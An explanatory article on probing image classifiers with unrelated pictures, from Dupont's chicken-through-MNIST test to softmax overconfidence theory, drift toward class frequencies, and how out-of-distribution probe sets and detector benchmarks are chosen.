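# Testing image classifiers with unrelated photographs: how it is done and what it can show

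## What the test is and where it came from

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list. A digit classifier has ten names, 0 to 9, and its builders normally test it on images of digits that were not in its training data. They can also give it pictures unrelated to the list, such as a chicken or a shirt. A collection of such pictures is called a *probe set*. None of the pictures has a correct label, so the tester can't score the answers and instead looks at which names the classifier returns and how much probability it assigns to them.

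In the blog post *Passing a Chicken through an MNIST Model* (2018), Emilien Dupont ran a small version of this test. He trained a simple convolutional network on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the network got about 98% of the test digits right. He then converted a picture of a chicken to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels, the format the network takes, and fed it in. The network gave a 99.9% probability that the picture was a 5, higher than it gave for many real 5s.

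The result for one chicken image could be a fluke, so Dupont also tested the network on 10,000 images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format as the digits. The network gave some digit a probability above 99% for 63.4% of these images, above 95% for 74.3%, and above 75% for 88.9%. Ranking the clothing and digit images by their top probability did not separate the two groups cleanly. Dupont had hoped the network would give each digit about 10% on the clothing images, though it is less obvious than it seems that a good classifier should do that. He credits the idea of using a chicken to a question he heard at a panel at NIPS 2017, a large machine learning conference.

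### Why the chicken has to be a digit

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score for each class, a *logit*. A function with the name softmax then turns the ten logits into ten probabilities. If zₖ is the logit of class k, its probability is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₉)]

The ten results are all positive and add up to 1. The fixed list of answers is the classifier's *label space*. It has no eleventh option for "none of these", so the classifier divides all the probability among the ten labels for any input. The closest it can come to "none of these" is 10% for each label, which requires ten equal logits.

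Only the differences between logits matter in this formula. Suppose the logit for 5 is 10 and the other nine are 0: the 5 gets 99.96%. Now subtract 20 from all of them, so that the 5 stands at −10 and the rest at −20. The 5 still gets 99.96%. A picture can score badly on every digit and come out as a near-certain 5 because it scores less badly there. One might hope to use the overall level of the logits as a sign that nothing fits, but softmax throws it away. (The usual training loss works on the same probabilities, so it does not pin that level down either.)

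The exponential also turns modest leads in the logits into high probabilities. With the other nine logits equal, a lead of 3.3 gives the top class 75%, a lead of 6.8 gives it 99%, and a lead of 9.1 gives it the chicken's 99.9%. Doubling all the logits raises a 75% answer to almost 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, point to this fast growth as a common source of high-confidence errors. *Confidence* in this literature means the largest softmax probability, which need not match how often the answer is right.

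The lack of an eleventh answer for "not a digit" is only part of the explanation, though. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fed 10,000 images of pure random noise to an MNIST network and counted an error whenever it gave any digit a probability above 50%. With a softmax output layer, the error rate was 98.35%, and the average confidence on those errors was 92.8%. When they replaced the softmax with ten independent yes-or-no outputs, which can all be "no", the error rate fell only to 68%.

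### What counts as unrelated

The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) traces the problem to the closed-world assumption. Most models are trained on the assumption that later inputs will come from the same source as the training data. An image is *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from that source and shows one of the trained classes, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from another source.

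That second definition covers a lot of ground, because two separate things can change. In a *semantic shift* the image shows none of the trained classes. In a *covariate shift* it shows a trained class, but in a changed style or condition. Writing Y for the label and X for the pixels, *COOkeD* (2025) defines semantic shift as a change in P(Y) that brings in new classes, and covariate shift as a change in P(X) while the classes stay familiar. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes and gives driving examples: a bicycle, for a system that has never learned the category, is a semantic shift, and night-time is a covariate shift. For a digit classifier the combinations look like this:

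| | Trained classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| **MNIST style** | an MNIST test digit | Fashion-MNIST clothing |
| **Changed style** | a house number in a street photograph | a chicken |

Researchers label the bottom left cell differently. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, counts a blurry dog as in-distribution for a classifier trained to recognise dogs, because the classifier should still recognise it. Other researchers would call the same picture OOD. The label "OOD" alone is therefore ambiguous, and it is better to say each time whether the class, the style or both have changed.

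This distinction matters for *OOD detectors*, which score each input and reject it as foreign when the score passes a threshold. They are usually meant to catch new classes, but *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that existing detectors relied heavily on changes of style. They did well when the foreign images also looked different, and much worse when familiar classes appeared in an unfamiliar style. A detector that rejects the chicken may have reacted only to the difference in appearance between a shrunken photograph and pen strokes on a plain background.

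Researchers also divide probe images into *near* OOD images, which resemble the trained classes, and *far* OOD images, which have little in common with them. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, classes Fashion-MNIST as near OOD for a digit classifier because its images share the plain background of the digits. It classes textures, scenes and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 as far OOD. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) still uses that division. By this convention, Dupont's clothing images are near OOD, although he described them as very far from the training data, and his chicken image is far OOD.

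Whether a probe set is near or far depends on the classifier being tested. CIFAR-10 is far for a classifier trained on MNIST but near for one trained on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in a hundred other classes. Researchers also haven't settled how to draw the line between near and far. Zhang and colleagues sorted the probe sets for CIFAR by content. For ImageNet, whose thousand classes have no obvious boundary, they sorted the sets by how well detectors had performed on them, so "near" in that benchmark partly means "hard for detectors". *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead measures distance using the features of CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. By this measure, the street-number dataset SVHN is at a middle distance from CIFAR and far from Tiny ImageNet.

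Results on detectors often include two numbers, FPR@95 and AUROC. FPR@95 is the share of probe images that a detector accepts as familiar at the threshold where it accepts 95% of in-distribution images, so lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a random in-distribution image scores as more familiar than a random probe image, so guessing gives 0.5. Some authors, including Zhang and colleagues, treat the probe images as the positive class. This leaves AUROC unchanged, but FPR@95 then means the share of in-distribution images that the detector flags at the threshold where it catches 95% of probe images.

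### From evolved images to ordinary ones

Goodfellow and colleagues use the term "rubbish class" for inputs that a person would put in none of the trained categories, and they describe adding an extra output for these inputs as the traditional remedy. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, revived concern about such inputs in computer vision.

Nguyen and colleagues used artificial evolution. They kept an archive of the best image so far for each class, picked an image from it, mutated it at random, and stored the result under any class for which the network gave it a higher probability than the current best image. Against an MNIST network with an error rate of 0.94%, the median confidence reached 99.99% within 200 generations, on images that look nothing like digits. A network for ImageNet (1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes) was harder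 to fool. When evolution changed pixels one by one, median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations. When it changed small programs that draw regular patterns, the median was 88.11% after 5,000. The researchers had hoped to get recognisable pictures, but the images they got instead became known as *fooling images*.

Those networks are now outdated, but *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiments on two later designs, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16, and still obtained fooling images with high confidence on both.

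Hendrycks and Gimpel used a simpler method in 2016, testing their classifiers on images from other existing datasets. They gave their MNIST classifier handwritten characters from other alphabets (Omniglot), letters in printed typefaces (notMNIST) and black-and-white CIFAR-10 photographs. They gave their CIFAR classifiers photographs of scenes. Dupont ran essentially the same test two years later, and it is still in use. For example, *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) tests ImageNet models on microscopy images and Rangoli, a South Asian decorative art of geometric and floral patterns. The models' answers were spread across many unrelated labels.

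People often mention unrelated photographs together with adversarial examples, and Dupont loosely calls his photographs of chicken and clothes "natural" adversarial examples. The two differ in ways that affect what one can conclude. To make an adversarial example, somebody takes a picture with a correct label, say a 5, and alters it imperceptibly until the classifier wrongly answers 7. A fooling image has no correct label, but it too comes from a search against a model. An unrelated photograph has no correct label and involves no search, because someone took it without any classifier in mind.

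A search can show that an image with some property exists, but not how common such images are. Nguyen and colleagues' 99.99% measures how well their search worked. Dupont's 63.4% is a frequency, and it estimates how often this network will give a very confident answer to a picture of this kind. The estimate holds only if nobody picked the images for their results, because trying fifty animals and publishing only the chicken is also a search.

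### Four questions people bring to the test

The most direct use of the test is to check whether a classifier becomes less confident when an image belongs to none of its classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST digit classifier had a mean confidence of 86% on Omniglot characters, 87% on the black-and-white photographs and 92% on notMNIST letters. These figures are high, but confidence on such images still tended to be lower than on digits the classifier got right, and the difference was large enough for Hendrycks and Gimpel to base a simple detector on it.

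Other testers want to know which features of an image determine the network's answer. The evolved images may show some of them. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly found vertical bars in the images that the MNIST network labelled 1, and a horizontal bar in the lower half of those it labelled 2. The network plausibly uses those strokes to recognise real digits. But Goodfellow and colleagues found that 45.3% of their network's errors on random noise were 5s and none were 8s, even though random noise contains no real strokes. Some networks evidently give one answer more often than others when the image is meaningless. Dupont used a different network, so this does not explain its answer for the chicken, but it is a good reason not to assume that the chicken photograph contains the shape of a 5.

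The test can also compare two models that score the same on the benchmark but may differ elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved images against one and showed them to the other. The two MNIST networks agreed on the label for 46% of the images, on average over both directions, and the two ImageNet networks for 64%. Both rates are far above chance but low for networks with the same design and training data. Because the images were evolved against one network in each pair, neither rate can be used as an estimate of agreement on ordinary photographs.

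Another question is whether the model can safely be used where strange inputs will reach it. Yang and colleagues give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies, and the more serious one of a car that meets something it never saw in training and should hand control to the driver. The chicken photograph is least useful for this question, because hardly anyone will send a picture of a chicken to a digit reader. The inputs that matter are the strange ones a particular use will actually produce, and how strict the model should be about them also depends on the use. A photo-sorting program would be useless if it refused everything that departed from its training data. Yang and colleagues note that one may want exactly this from a model for medical images, even when the scan shows a familiar condition but is of an unfamiliar kind.

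## What classifiers do far from their training data

Research on neural networks has produced two opposite predictions about how a digit classifier will respond to a photograph of a chicken. One is that confidence rises as images get further from the training data, until the network is almost certain of some digit. The other is that the ten probabilities drift towards the frequencies of the digits in the training set, about 10% each, whatever the picture shows. A theorem supports the first prediction, while experiments on eight datasets and some theory support the second. A tester should write down both predictions before running the test, because either result is easy to explain afterwards.

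### Confidence along a ray

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved the theorem for networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes max(0, t), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

For any one image, each unit is therefore either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so the logits are an affine function of the pixels, Vx + a. Here x is the list of pixel values, V is a matrix with one row of weights vₖ for each class, and a holds one constant aₖ for each class. When the image changes enough to switch a unit, V and a change. A finite network has finitely many on/off patterns, so the space of all inputs is divided into finitely many regions, each with its own V and a. Each region is convex, meaning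 that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Now multiply every pixel value of x by a growing number α. The points αx form a ray that starts at the all-black image and runs outwards through x. Because the regions are convex, the ray can't leave one and come back to it later, and because there are finitely many, it eventually has no new ones to enter. Beyond some α it stays in a single region for good, and there the logit of class k is

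zₖ(αx) = α(vₖ · x) + aₖ

where vₖ · x means multiplying each pixel value by its weight and adding up the results. The lead of the top class k over another class j is

zₖ(αx) − zⱼ(αx) = α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + (aₖ − aⱼ)

This lead grows in proportion to α, without limit. The confidence equals 1 / [1 + the sum of exp(−lead) over the other classes], so it approaches 1 as α grows. For example, if the constants are all equal and the top digit's lead over each of the other nine grows by 0.5 per unit of α, its probability is 15% at α = 1, 94% at α = 10 and 99.96% at α = 20.

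The theorem requires that no region's V contain two identical rows. If the top two classes had the same row, their lead over each other would stay fixed at aₖ − aⱼ and they would share the probability. Even with different rows, two classes can tie for a particular x, but such images fill no volume, so the theorem holds for "almost any" x rather than every x. Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks it. They don't prove that trained networks meet it, though, and they say how to enforce it is an open question. A simple feedforward network breaks the condition if every unit in some layer is off in the final region. No information about the image then gets past that layer, so all the rows of V are zero and the output is a constant that depends only on the biases, the fixed numbers each layer adds.

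The theorem also covers convolutional and residual layers, pooling, and the leaky variant of ReLU. Batch normalisation doesn't change the argument, since at test time it only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't change it either. It divides all the logits by a constant, so the gap between the top logit and the others still grows without limit. Radial basis function networks, by contrast, do become uncertain far from their training data. Each logit in such a network is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training images. The bumps fade with distance, so far away all the logits approach zero, and Hein and colleagues prove that every class gets a nearly equal probability.

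### How far pixels can go

Real images can't lie far along this ray because pixel values only run from 0 for black to 1 for white. A white digit on a black background is already at the limit, and at α = 2 its strokes would have to be twice as bright as white. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason.

They also took 10,000 images of uniform random noise and searched for the smallest magnification α, starting from 1, at which the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for the MNIST classifier, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. After they clipped the magnified images to the valid range of pixel values, the MNIST classifier was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of them, and the other three classifiers were on more than 99%. Multiplying uniform noise by 1.5 and clipping it turns a third of the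 pixels pure white, and the result is a valid image file. Limiting pixel values therefore does not rule out near-certain answers to meaningless pictures. But these pictures came from a search, so the percentages do not measure how often classifiers are this confident about ordinary photographs.

Hein and colleagues trained a second set of networks to give uniform outputs on noise, including noise that they had altered to raise the networks' confidence. This training raised the median threshold α to about 3 × 10¹⁵ for MNIST but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

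The theorem does not cover many newer classifiers, such as the transformer ViT, because they use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations separately for each input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) examines how this affects infinitely wide networks trained to predict a number. Without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to average outputs that grow without bound. With one normalisation layer anywhere in the network, the average output stays bounded for any training set and any input. In the paper's small experiments, the outputs of plain ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while those of networks with one normalisation layer levelled off.

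However, the bound may still be high enough to allow near-certain answers. A lead of 9.1 is enough to give a digit a probability of 99.9%, and the result doesn't guarantee a bound below that. The guarantee also depends on how the network was trained. Ziomek and colleagues show that a network with layer normalisation can have weights that fit the training data as well as possible and still produce arbitrarily large outputs elsewhere.

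### Drift towards the class frequencies

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency. They compared network outputs with the *optimal constant solution* (OCS), the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network could not see its input. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, suppose that a share qₖ of the training images belongs to class k and that the network always answers with the probabilities pₖ. Its average loss is

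−(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + …)

which is smallest when each pₖ equals qₖ. The OCS is therefore the list of class frequencies. In MNIST these run from 9.0% for the 5 to 11.2% for the 1. A classifier trained on medical scans of which 90% are healthy has an OCS of 90% "healthy", so drift towards the OCS would make it fairly confident about a chicken. The prediction of low confidence holds only for roughly balanced training sets.

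Kang and colleagues trained on these eight datasets:

| Trained on | Tested on |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | the same classes with synthetic corruptions |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | artistic renditions and sketches of those classes |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | photographs, clip art and art |
| BREEDS living-17 | new subclasses of the same classes |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | new subclasses of the same classes |
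| SkinLesionPixels | skin images from patients in other countries |
| UTKFace, for predicting age | blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews, text | reviews by other users |

The *OOD score* measures how different each test set is from the training set. For images, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes features, and a linear classifier is then fitted to these features to tell the two sets apart. The score is the average probability that the linear classifier gives to the right answer on the test set. A score of 0.5 means that it can't tell the sets apart, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

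They measured the distance between an output and the OCS with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. They computed it for each input and averaged the results over the test set. With ten equally common classes, the divergence is 2.30 for a completely certain answer, 0.51 for an answer of 50% with the rest spread evenly over the other nine classes, and 0 for ten equal probabilities. Averaging the outputs before computing the distance can be misleading. If a network is completely certain about every picture but picks each digit equally often, its average output is 10% per digit, and the distance from that average to the OCS is 0. Computing the distance for each picture first gives 2.30.

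As the OOD score rose, the networks' outputs moved closer to the OCS. This trend was fairly consistent across the datasets, for convolutional networks and transformers, and for three different losses. One of the losses trains a network to predict both a number and a margin of error, and the predicted margin grew as inputs became less like the training data. This is evidence that the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero, which would have made the predicted margin smaller.

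Whether the drift is useful also depends on the loss. Kang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks to predict a reward of +1 for naming the right class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. Naming any fixed class brings an average reward of −3.5, so abstaining has the highest reward under the OCS, and the network abstained more often as the images got noisier. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

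These results are less direct evidence about chickens than they look, because every row of the table is a covariate shift and no classifier was given a picture from outside its classes. The Amazon comparison also uses only test reviews that the network got wrong. This was meant to make the shift larger, but wrong answers tend to have lower confidence anyway. The paper also mentions that a test set drawn from a narrow part of the training data can have a high OOD score without being difficult, and that the distances are comparable only between test sets with a similar mix of labels. The score would also be of little use for ranking probe sets that are very different from the training data, because a linear classifier can probably tell both chickens and shirts from digits almost perfectly, so both would score near 1.

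### Why the features shrink

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to smaller activations inside the network. They measured size by the *norm*, which is the square root of the sum of the squared values. They rotated MNIST digits and added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, and at each layer measured the norm after multiplying the activations by the layer's weights. In the later layers, the norm fell as the rotation or noise increased, and it fell further with each layer. A smaller share of the activations also lay in the directions to which the next layer's weights respond most strongly. The weights are trained to detect patterns in the training images, and a foreign image produces less of these patterns.

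When little of the image's signal reaches the later layers, the biases determine the output. To check this, Kang and colleagues replaced the input to a late layer with zeros and computed the network's output, which closely matched the OCS. They found the same pattern in a larger ImageNet network, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it did not depend on whether the network used batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

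Their theory covers the simpler case of a two-class ReLU network without biases, trained by gradient descent in infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that such training favours the smallest weights that still separate the classes by a fixed margin. In deep and wide networks this makes each weight matrix close to rank one, so it responds mainly to one direction in its input. Training images must have large features on average for the network to separate them. An image loses most of its signal at any layer where its activations have little component along that direction. When Kang and colleagues add a bias to the last layer, the value of that bias depends only on the labels of the training images closest to the decision boundary. It approximates the OCS if those images have the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

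The measurements support the hypothesis that foreign images miss the favoured directions, but the theory does not show that photographs of chickens have small features. The theorem's upper limit on the output also contains a term that does not vanish as the network gets deeper, so the theorem describes a mechanism but does not guarantee outputs near zero.

Later work mostly agrees that foreign images produce features with smaller norms. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that, with ordinary cross-entropy training, the features of foreign images cluster near the origin instead of spreading along the boundaries between classes. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) also finds smaller norms in networks trained without labels. After training on CIFAR-10, norms were slightly smaller for new CIFAR-10 images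 than for the training images, and much smaller for CIFAR-100 images. Swapping the two datasets gave the same result.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) suggests a related mechanism, in which the small weights that help a network tell its known classes apart also suppress information that could have identified an image as unfamiliar. The paper's detector improved when it used activations from both before and after this suppression.

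This is not a general rule. *Mahalanobis++* (2025), whose comparison includes four vision transformers with exactly the same architecture, reports that some models violate the basic assumption of detectors that rely on feature norms. It also shows that small norms can make a detector miss foreign images. A Mahalanobis detector flags an image when its features are too far from those of the trained classes, allowing for how the features normally vary. When the experimenters halved the norms of the foreign images' features, the detector accepted all of the images as familiar.

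Kang and colleagues report two exceptions. Digits altered by an adversarial method had larger norms than the original digits at every layer, and the outputs moved away from the OCS. The second exception involved a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. It behaved as expected when the faces were blurred, but when they were covered in impulse noise (scattered specks), the norms grew, the outputs moved away from the OCS and the predicted ages went up. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, a foreign image can have large features because it contains a lot of something the network uses.

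### How one scale produces both results

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, connect the two predictions. Leaving biases aside, each logit is the norm of the features, times the norm of that class's weights, times the cosine of the angle between them. Changing the feature norm alone therefore multiplies all the logits by the same number. Take three classes and logits of s × (4, 0, 0), where s is the scale of the features:

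| s | Logits | Top confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.58 |
| 1 | (4, 0, 0) | 0.965 |
| 2 | (8, 0, 0) | 0.9993 |

Let s = 1 for a typical training image. Kang and colleagues describe what happens as s falls towards 0, while Hein and colleagues describe what happens as it rises. Both descriptions can be true of the same network. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the pixels by α multiplies the logits by α, so brightening any picture raises s. An image with unfamiliar content has a lower s if the weights respond less to what it contains. The theory of Kang and colleagues only allows inputs up to a fixed norm, so it does not cover arbitrarily large α.

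The two papers use "far" in different senses, as Pearce and colleagues point out. Hein and colleagues mean images whose pixel values have been multiplied by a large number, though a digit scaled up this way is arguably still a digit. Pearce and colleagues mean unfamiliar images with ordinary pixel values, such as a photograph of a chicken. In diagrams with two input dimensions, scaling up is the most obvious way to move away from the training data, and Pearce and colleagues think such diagrams have given people the wrong intuition about images.

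*Exactness at Inference* (2026) also concludes that each result holds in its own regime, but part of its explanation does not work for classifiers. It argues that a softmax output cannot diverge. The probabilities are bounded, but the logits can still grow without limit, which drives the confidence to 1. It also argues that normalisation layers bound the activations. This is true of layer normalisation but not of batch normalisation at test time.

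The table also shows that a classifier can remain confident when its features shrink. Suppose a digit classifier gives a typical digit a lead of 15 over each of the other nine. An image with half the feature norm and the same angles has a lead of 7.5, which still gives 99.5% confidence. Confidence drops to 50% only at a lead of 2.2, when the norm is about 15% of its usual value. A network's outputs can therefore move towards the OCS as Kang and colleagues describe while its confidence stays high on most of the pictures in a probe set.

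Pearce and colleagues give a simplified formula in which confidence depends on the norm of the features and also on the cosine of their angle to the nearest class, which they treat as a measure of how familiar the combination of features is. With ten classes, a norm of 10 and a cosine of 1, the confidence is 99.99%. Halving the norm reduces it to 96.6%, halving the cosine reduces it to 98.0%, and halving both reduces it to 70%. The formula assumes an ideally symmetric arrangement of the classes, so it is a guide to the direction of these effects but can't predict a particular network's output.

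### Where the chicken fits

The average results for digit classifiers lean towards drift, but only part of the way. Besides the magnified noise, Hein and colleagues measured the mean confidence of their ordinary networks on unrelated datasets and on smoothed noise, all with valid pixel values:

| Trained on | Own test images | Other datasets | Smoothed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 49.2–82.1% | 46.3% |
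| SVHN | 98.0% | 72.2–73.2% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 73.8–80.0% | 82.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 53.1–59.2% | 61.4% |

Every network was less confident on foreign images than on its own test images, but its confidence stayed far above the top probability in its OCS. That probability is about 11% for MNIST, 19% for SVHN (where the digit 1 is much more common than the others), 10% for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100. For MNIST, confidence also fell in the order that drift predicts, from 82.1% on handwritten letters to 65.4% on clothing, 49.2% on grey photographs and 46.3% on noise. In the other networks, confidence did not fall steadily as images got stranger. The SVHN network was about equally confident on all the foreign sets, and both CIFAR networks were more confident on noise than on any set of real photographs.

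Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on MNIST and tested it on clothing, house numbers and two sets of small photographs. A detector based on the softmax output had an AUROC of 96.3%, while one that modelled where the digits' features normally lie reached 99.5%. So most of the unrelated images that the softmax output failed to separate from digits did have unusual features, and the classifier lost this information only in its last step. Pearce and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to *softmax extrapolation*, in which features fall outside the clusters of the training classes but the softmax is still confident. (Their estimate also includes the effect of ambiguous digits, which rightly get low confidence and make the threshold harder to set.) Softmax extrapolation was the larger problem for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but on average over five training sets, it mattered less than unrelated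 and familiar images ending up with the same features.

The chicken's pixels are bounded, so it does not illustrate the theorem's limit, but it may well involve extrapolation on a smaller scale. The published probability of 99.9% is consistent with several possibilities. The chicken's features could be smaller than those of a typical digit and still leave a lead of 9.1. They could also be unusually large, if only because a photograph with a light background has more bright pixels than a pen stroke on black. Or the picture could contain something that the network uses to recognise a 5, as specks apparently passed for wrinkles.

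Differences between networks are also unexplained. Dupont's percentages imply that his network had a mean confidence of at least 85% on clothing, compared with 65% for Hein and colleagues' network, though both had learned the same digits. Hein and colleagues used weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is known to reduce overconfidence, but nobody has compared the two networks under the same conditions. Kang and colleagues say they can't yet specify which kinds of foreign input produce the drift, or how strongly.

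Neither line of research explains why the answer was a 5. The theorem establishes only that some class wins, and the weights in the final region determine which one. The drift would, if anything, lead to a different digit, because 5 is the rarest digit in the MNIST training set and biases that matched the class frequencies would slightly favour a 1.

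## Choosing the probe images

One of the digit networks that Hein and colleagues tested had a mean confidence of 82.1% on handwritten letters and 49.2% on grey photographs. On a probe set with equal numbers of both, its mean would be about 66%, and a tester could get any mean between 49.2% and 82.1% by changing the mix. Every result therefore depends on both the classifier and the probe set.

### Why there is no neutral sample

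Drawing a random sample from all the images that are not digits requires a rule for how likely each image is, and every rule favours some kind of image. If all possible grids of 28 by 28 grey values are equally likely, practically every draw looks like static. A draw from the photographs on the internet favours whatever people like to photograph and share. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) point out in *In or Out?* that nobody can sample at random from the concepts a classifier might encounter in use, and that one often can't be sure a "true" distribution of foreign inputs exists.

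*GradPCA* (2025) includes a short proof that no detector does well on every possible probe set. Because a detector divides all images into those it accepts and those it rejects, one can always assemble a foreign collection that it rejects no more often than familiar images. On that collection, the detector is no better than guessing. According to *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), whether a detector can be learned at all depends on which distributions one allows. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) finds that a weaker, non-uniform guarantee is often possible where a uniform one is not, which may explain why detectors work in practice.

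In 2018, researchers commonly tuned a detector on one foreign dataset and reported how well it did on that same dataset. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, proposed a protocol with three datasets, called OD-test. The detector learns from a set of familiar images, then uses a second, foreign set to choose its threshold. The tester measures how well it separates the familiar images from a third set that it has never seen. Shafaei and colleagues ran 308 combinations of datasets for each method, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, several sets of photographs and two kinds of noise. Half the test images were familiar, so guessing gave 50% accuracy.

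One of the methods was an ordinary two-way classifier trained to tell the first set from the second. It was almost perfect on that pair, but its average accuracy on the third set was only 68%. Even the best method for realistic photographs stayed below 80%. Those detectors are now old, but it is still true that adjusting a threshold until it rejects one kind of image, such as chickens, shows little about how it will handle another, such as shirts. Adding an eleventh class for "not a digit" has the same problem, because somebody has to choose the examples for it, and no finite set can cover everything that isn't a digit.

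### What each kind of set can answer

Synthetic patterns, such as noise, stripes or a plain black frame, are useful for testing what a classifier does when a camera fails or a file is corrupt. Bitterwolf and colleagues use 17 of them as pass-or-fail "unit tests". They are a poor guide to how a network classifies unrelated photographs. When Shafaei and colleagues gave one image of random noise to five ImageNet networks, the networks predicted chainlink fence, poncho, chain mail, window screen and cardigan, none with a probability above 32%. Most of those labels name things with a fine, regular texture similar to noise, which a photograph of a street lacks.

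Far domains, such as close-ups of textures or photographs of wild plants, show whether a classifier reacts to a complete change of subject. Passing this test proves little, although failing it is alarming. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) note in *Natural Adversarial Examples* that some of the usual far sets look anomalous from local image statistics alone. These sets are also narrow, since even one that covers a thousand plant species contains only plants.

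One might expect far images to be easy for every detector. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, tested this with 3.1 million images of small objects, mostly food, that they photographed as the objects fell through an industrial sorting machine. They trained classifiers on parts of this collection, such as seven kinds of almond product or twelve varieties of wheat. Their near sets contained other foods, and their far set contained things like glass and stones. An "extreme" set contained ordinary photographs from ImageNet and three other collections, and a synthetic set imitated camera failures and corrupted data. These are the FPR@95 values for four of the 22 detectors, averaged over all the classifiers:

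| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence (MSP) | 68.8% | 60.7% | 57.2% | 62.4% |
| OpenMax | 44.1% | 36.4% | 20.1% | 27.3% |
| ATS | 66.3% | 48.9% | 0.8% | 13.1% |
| GRAM | 35.7% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

With softmax confidence, the classifiers accepted more than half of the images in every column, including photographs of landscapes and animals. OpenMax, which adds a probability for "unknown" to the classifier's output, did better than ATS on near images but much worse on extreme ones. (ATS and GRAM both use activations from intermediate layers.) Testing only one kind of image would therefore have given the wrong ranking of OpenMax and ATS for the other kind. The extreme photographs also lack the sorting machine's uniform blue background, so a detector may be able to reject them on that basis alone.

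Everyday photographs are the right choice for testing how a classifier handles the pictures people ordinarily take and upload. OpenImage-O, for example, contains 17,632 images from a large general collection that human labellers judged to show none of ImageNet's classes. Such sets are difficult to use because everyday scenes are full of common objects, and a classifier with a thousand classes has been trained to recognize many of them.

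Testing whether a classifier can tell a trained class from similar ones requires images of similar classes that it was not trained on. Bitterwolf and colleagues built such a set, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They report results for each class separately, which shows large differences that an average would hide. Their best detector, a Mahalanobis detector on a vision transformer, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confused with the trained class "sea lion". It also accepted 84% of the donuts, which resemble the trained class "bagel", and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, which resemble "burrito". The fur seals can be identified from the images, since a similar network trained on more categories recognised 92% of them.

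In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) wanted near images that differ from ImageNet in class but resemble it as closely as possible in style. They took 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 21,000 categories that includes ImageNet's usual thousand. They first removed any category that includes a trained class or belongs to one, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the trained class "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because the category tree handles them inconsistently. For example, "herbivore" contains photographs of cattle but is not listed as a parent of "cattle".

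A harder problem was that a network may have learned something broader than its labels. A classifier trained only on "dog" and "vehicle" could have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat belongs to neither class, but "animal" would be a reasonable answer. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also removed such categories, then spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye and six more checking for mislabelled images.

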